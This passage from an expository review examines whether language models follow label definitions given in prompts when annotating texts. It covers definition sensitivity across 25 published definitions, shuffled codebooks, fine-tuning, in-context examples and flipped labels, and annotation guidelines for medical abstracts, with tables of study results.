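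The effect of a definition also depends on the subject and on the definition's wording. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found that models often relied on their own understanding in general tasks and gained more from explicit definitions in specialized ones. In a translation experiment in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), models used a word meaning supplied in the prompt 75% of the time when the prompt used "means" and 57% of the time when it used "may mean".

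### Twenty-five definitions

A model's annotations may change with the definition only because the wording is different. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, separated the effect of a definition's meaning from that of its wording. They collected 25 published definitions of six concepts and had Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 label the same texts under each definition. The models could choose "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate", the last for texts that lack a fact the definition requires.

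For each pair of competing definitions, the researchers calculated the share of texts that received different labels, then averaged over the pairs. They call the result definition sensitivity. They also paraphrased seven of the definitions twice without changing their requirements. The average disagreement between two wordings of one definition is the paraphrase floor. The table gives the range over the three models.

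| Concept | Labels changed by a competing definition | Labels changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1% | 5.6–12.0% |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7% | 11.7–15.2% |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1% | 10.9–13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4% | 7.6–11.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0% | 1.4–2.2% |
| Fake news | 14.3–61.0% | 4.9–22.2% |

In all 18 combinations of concept and model, a new definition changed 1.8 to 7.0 times as many labels as a paraphrase did. The models' explanations also fit the definitions. One text described about a dozen people protesting outside a high school. All three models included it under a definition that requires three participants and excluded it under one that requires 50, citing that minimum.

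The low figures for hate speech don't mean that its definitions agree, because there were few texts to disagree about. The researchers drew those 600 texts at random, and no model included more than 3.3% of them under any definition. The protest and assassination texts were chosen to include many borderline cases, which raises their figures.

Mamaev and colleagues had no correct labels to compare with, so they could not directly check whether a changed label was right. One pair of definitions allows a partial check. The stricter definition of assassination adds one requirement, that the target died, so any text that meets it also meets the looser one. Of the texts a model included under the stricter definition, it also included between 90.4% and 95.5% under the looser one. Perfect consistency would give 100%.

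### One label for fifty claims

The highest figure, 61.0%, comes from Sonnet's labels for fake news, and it is poor evidence that the model applied the definitions carefully. Some definitions of fake news depend on facts about the outlet that published a story, but the texts were 600 one-sentence claims that don't contain those facts. Sonnet also received the claims in twelve batches and usually gave a whole batch the same label.

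The model labeled nearly every claim "exclude" under one definition and "indeterminate" under two others. Under the fourth, it labeled four batches "indeterminate" and eight "exclude". The disagreement rates for the six pairs of definitions are therefore roughly 0, 33, 67, 67, 100 and 100%, which average 61%.

So the figure depends on which blanket label Sonnet chose for each prompt. "Indeterminate" may well be the right answer for a claim with no source. But when Sonnet labeled one of the four "indeterminate" batches again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". The 22.2% paraphrase floor has the same cause, since the labels from the three wordings of that definition differed only on those four batches. Without Sonnet's fake news labels, the highest definition sensitivity is Gemma's 53.7% for assassination.

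### A protest definition, revised

The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project that records protests in the United States, narrowed its definition between 2021 and 2024 to exclude labor strikes and the pickets of striking workers. This is concept shift of the same kind as the lower American threshold for hypertension, because the category keeps its name while its boundary moves.

Mamaev and colleagues applied both versions to the same 3,249 texts.

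| Model | Included, 2021 definition | Included, 2024 definition | Change, in points | From "include" to "exclude" | From "exclude" to "include" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.6% | 61.3% | −7.3 | 264 texts | 10 texts |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 66.1% | 57.6% | −8.5 | 284 texts | 8 texts |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.0% | 70.3% | −1.7 | 309 texts | 14 texts |

The direction of the label changes is better evidence that the model followed the rule than their number. The revision changed 9.7% to 20.3% of all labels, only about one and a half times as many as a paraphrase of a protest definition did. But labels changed from "include" to "exclude" about 20 to 35 times as often as the reverse, which would be unlikely if the model were only reacting to new wording.

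Sonnet's small net change is misleading for the same reason. Sonnet moved more texts from "include" to "exclude" than either of the other models. For its "include" total to fall by only 1.7 points, about 240 more texts must have moved from "indeterminate" to "include" than in the opposite direction. The revised definition doesn't obviously justify this shift. Some of it may be noise, since about 5% of Sonnet's protest labels changed when the researchers reran the same prompts.

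### Definitions under the wrong names

A second study, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), reached a much less favorable result. It shuffled which definition went with which category name. For example, the definition of a rally might appear under the name "march", and a model that follows the definitions should then answer "march" for a report of a rally. The study used three collections of political texts with 8, 12 and 49 categories.

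| Texts | Model | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | Mistral-7B | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| US protests | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | Mistral-7B | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Party platforms | Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
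| Party platforms | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

The results for Mistral-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, are averages over ten shuffles of 1,000 texts each. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model come from one shuffle and 200 texts, so they are less certain. Mistral followed the new definitions in 3% to 13% of cases, at best barely above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight protest categories at random.

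Part of the conflict may lie inside the prompt. Mishra and colleagues left the text of each definition unchanged. Their datasets came from Halterman and Keith, whose codebook (the written rules for annotators), printed in *Codebook LLMs* (2024), begins its definition of a riot with "A riot is a violent clash". If that text appears under the name "assassination", a model that answers "riot" is still following part of the prompt.

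In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with their own shuffling test. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had weighted F1 scores below 0.2 on it, but parts of the prompts still used the original names, so He and colleagues don't attribute the low scores to familiar label meanings alone.

Their other results come from a task in which models classified what one political actor did to another, using 15 categories. With only the category names, the models had an average macro-F1 of 0.457. A written codebook with short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. Yet listing the codebook's entries in reverse order changed 21.2% of the predictions on a subset of the texts, while accuracy stayed about the same.

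In a test that left the category names unchanged, Halterman and Keith added a note to a category's definition that it "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant", and inserted a sentence about elephants into some documents. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both the note and the elephant sentence are present. The two models they tested, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did poorly. In a separate example, a model classified a call for more education funding under a welfare category whose definition explicitly excludes education.

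### Fine-tuning on one codebook

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on human labels from each collection. Scores under the original codebook improved in all six cases. When the researchers shuffled the definitions again, the models kept the original labels 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points more often than before fine-tuning. They followed the new definitions less often for the protest texts, and more often in only one of the six cases, by two points.

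This is what one would expect when the training data follow a single convention. Every training label agreed with the same codebook, so a model could reach the lowest possible loss without using the definitions.

Training on several conventions at once should make the definition useful to a model. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small content moderation model, about 1% of the size of frontier models, trained on contradictory examples so that it has to read the written policy to find the right label. Its developers claim that it interprets policies instead of memorizing them, and that a platform can change its standard by editing the policy document. This is their own assessment, but the design addresses the weakness in ordinary fine-tuning, because including the policy in the input makes the contradictions harmless.

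### What labeled examples add

Labeled examples in the prompt had more influence than definitions. For each text, Mishra and colleagues searched the training set for the 8 to 20 most similar texts and added them to the prompt with their labels. This raised Mistral's weighted F1 from 0.548 to 0.774 on political violence and from 0.404 to 0.551 on party platforms, with little gain on protests. Most of the improvement came from the labels. Giving each text the most common label among its similar texts, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the gain on the first two collections.

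The researchers then combined examples with shuffled definitions. When every definition had a new name but the examples kept their old labels, Mistral scored about 0.02 under the new scheme. Relabeling the examples to match the new definitions raised the score to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the collection. Under the original scheme, with matching definitions and labels, it was between 0.55 and 0.77.

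An experiment on word meanings supports the same conclusion. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), the prompt gave a word a new meaning, but a sentence that used the word in some other unusual way could override that instruction.

An organization that revises its definition therefore has to revise its examples too. If a prompt combined the Crowd Counting Consortium's 2024 definition with examples labeled in 2021, the pickets among those examples would lead the model to keep including strikes.

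### Flipped labels, 2023 to 2025

Researchers had been testing for several years whether examples in a prompt could override what a model learned in pretraining. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a team mostly from Google gave models 16 examples of each class with the labels reversed, so that positive film reviews were labeled "negative". Small models hardly changed their answers. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct examples to 22.5% with reversed ones, measured against the original labels, which means it had mostly adopted the reversed rule.

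Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to carry out requests, made models less able to follow reversed labels. Accuracy was scored against the original labels, so a low score meant that a model had followed the reversed ones. When all the labels were reversed, a version of Google's PaLM without instruction tuning fell to 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn from examples but strengthens its existing associations even more.

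*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with ordinary ones. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, and none learned to classify correctly under the reversed label meanings. These results fit the poor performance of Mistral-7B, which is both small and instruction-tuned.

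### A moved boundary and a misleading name

The 2026 studies by Mamaev and by Mishra differ in what a model has to do. To follow the Crowd Counting Consortium's revision, a model has to stop counting a nurses' picket as a protest. The word "protest" still means roughly what it did, and the definition only has to settle borderline cases. With a shuffled codebook, the model has to answer "march" when it reads about a rally, which contradicts what it has learned about both words.

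Familiar meanings interfere with new definitions given in a prompt. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses prompts that redefine "doctor" as "forest" and tests whether "hospital" still affects the answer. In most of the word families tested, the model had more trouble following the redefinition when its ordinary association was stronger.

Most real changes of convention move a category's boundary but keep its name. Hypertension is still called hypertension at 130/80, and platforms that define hate speech differently use the same term. Mamaev and colleagues' experiment is therefore the closer test of whether a prompt can convey a target's rule, and its results support a qualified yes. The shuffled codebooks test a rarer case, such as an organization that reuses an old category name for something new. A developer could avoid that conflict by choosing a new name.

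The two studies differ in more than the kind of change. Mamaev and colleagues used newer models, gave them one definition at a time and asked whether each text met it. Mishra and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and asked them to choose among 8 to 49 categories. Running both tests on the same models would show how much each difference matters. None of the shuffling experiments here includes a 2026 frontier model, so the 3% to 13% figure shouldn't be applied to one.

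Stronger models still disagree about written definitions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro label chatbot conversations using the same detailed definitions of harmful content, and the models disagreed 191 times. One cause was an instruction on how cautious to be, because models given the same level, "high" or "moderate", drew the line in different places. When the small GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus, it flagged too much in 93% of cases, often because it matched a harmful keyword and did not apply the exclusions that followed.

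### When nobody has written the rule down

A prompt can only contain a definition that someone has written down, and written guidelines often leave out part of the convention. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the annotation guidelines for a collection of medical abstracts. Experts had marked every disease name in the abstracts and sorted the names into four categories.

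| Instructions to GPT-4o | F1, exact text and category | F1, disease roughly located, any category |
|---|---|---|
| A short task description | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| The experts' guidelines | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Guidelines revised automatically | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Guidelines revised with a human expert | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The last column shows that GPT-4o could find most of the diseases without any guidelines. It lacked the experts' conventions for where a name begins and ends and which category it belongs to. Some of these conventions came from the medical vocabularies behind the collection. One vocabulary lists "tumor" as a disease, so the experts marked it, while GPT-4o often did not. The experts also marked "DM" as myotonic dystrophy because the vocabulary already used "MD" for muscular dystrophy. Human annotators learn such conventions in training sessions, where someone corrects their first attempts.

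The revision process imitated those sessions. GPT-4o annotated a sample of five abstracts, a program compared its annotations with the experts' labels, and a second copy of the model rewrote the guidelines to prevent the same mistakes. The improvement therefore came from labeled examples, which the model had turned into written rules.

An incomplete codebook also limits what a better model can achieve. In *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), Halterman and Keith distinguish errors in applying a definition from errors caused by an incomplete definition, and argue that a more accurate model removes only the first kind. Suppose a tenth of the articles are about strikes, which the researcher wants to exclude but forgets to mention in the codebook. A model that reads "protest" broadly will overstate the share of protests by ten points, and a more capable model will do so more consistently.

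Even a complete definition may require a fact that the text omits, such as the size of the crowd. Under one of Mamaev and colleagues' protest definitions, Gemma labeled 9.1% of the texts "include" and 63.2% "indeterminate". If every text needs a yes or a no, the share counted as protests could be anywhere from 9.1% to 72.3%, depending on how the researcher treats missing facts. That choice is part of the convention, but definitions often leave it out.

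A radiologist's sense of how dense a shadow must be to count as pneumonia is hard to write down, but labeled cases can convey it, as 32 labeled rows conveyed something about a new state's rules in the census experiments. To find the cases that distinguish one convention from another, a developer can write several plausible definitions, run the model with each, and ask the hospital's radiologists to label only the images on which the answers differ. This takes fewer labels than finding those cases by random sampling. The method misses any habit that none of the definitions covers, so a small random sample is still worth labeling.

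If the hospital has no labeled cases and its radiologists can't describe their rule, the developer has nothing to put in the prompt, and the model will apply whatever notion of pneumonia it acquired in pretraining.
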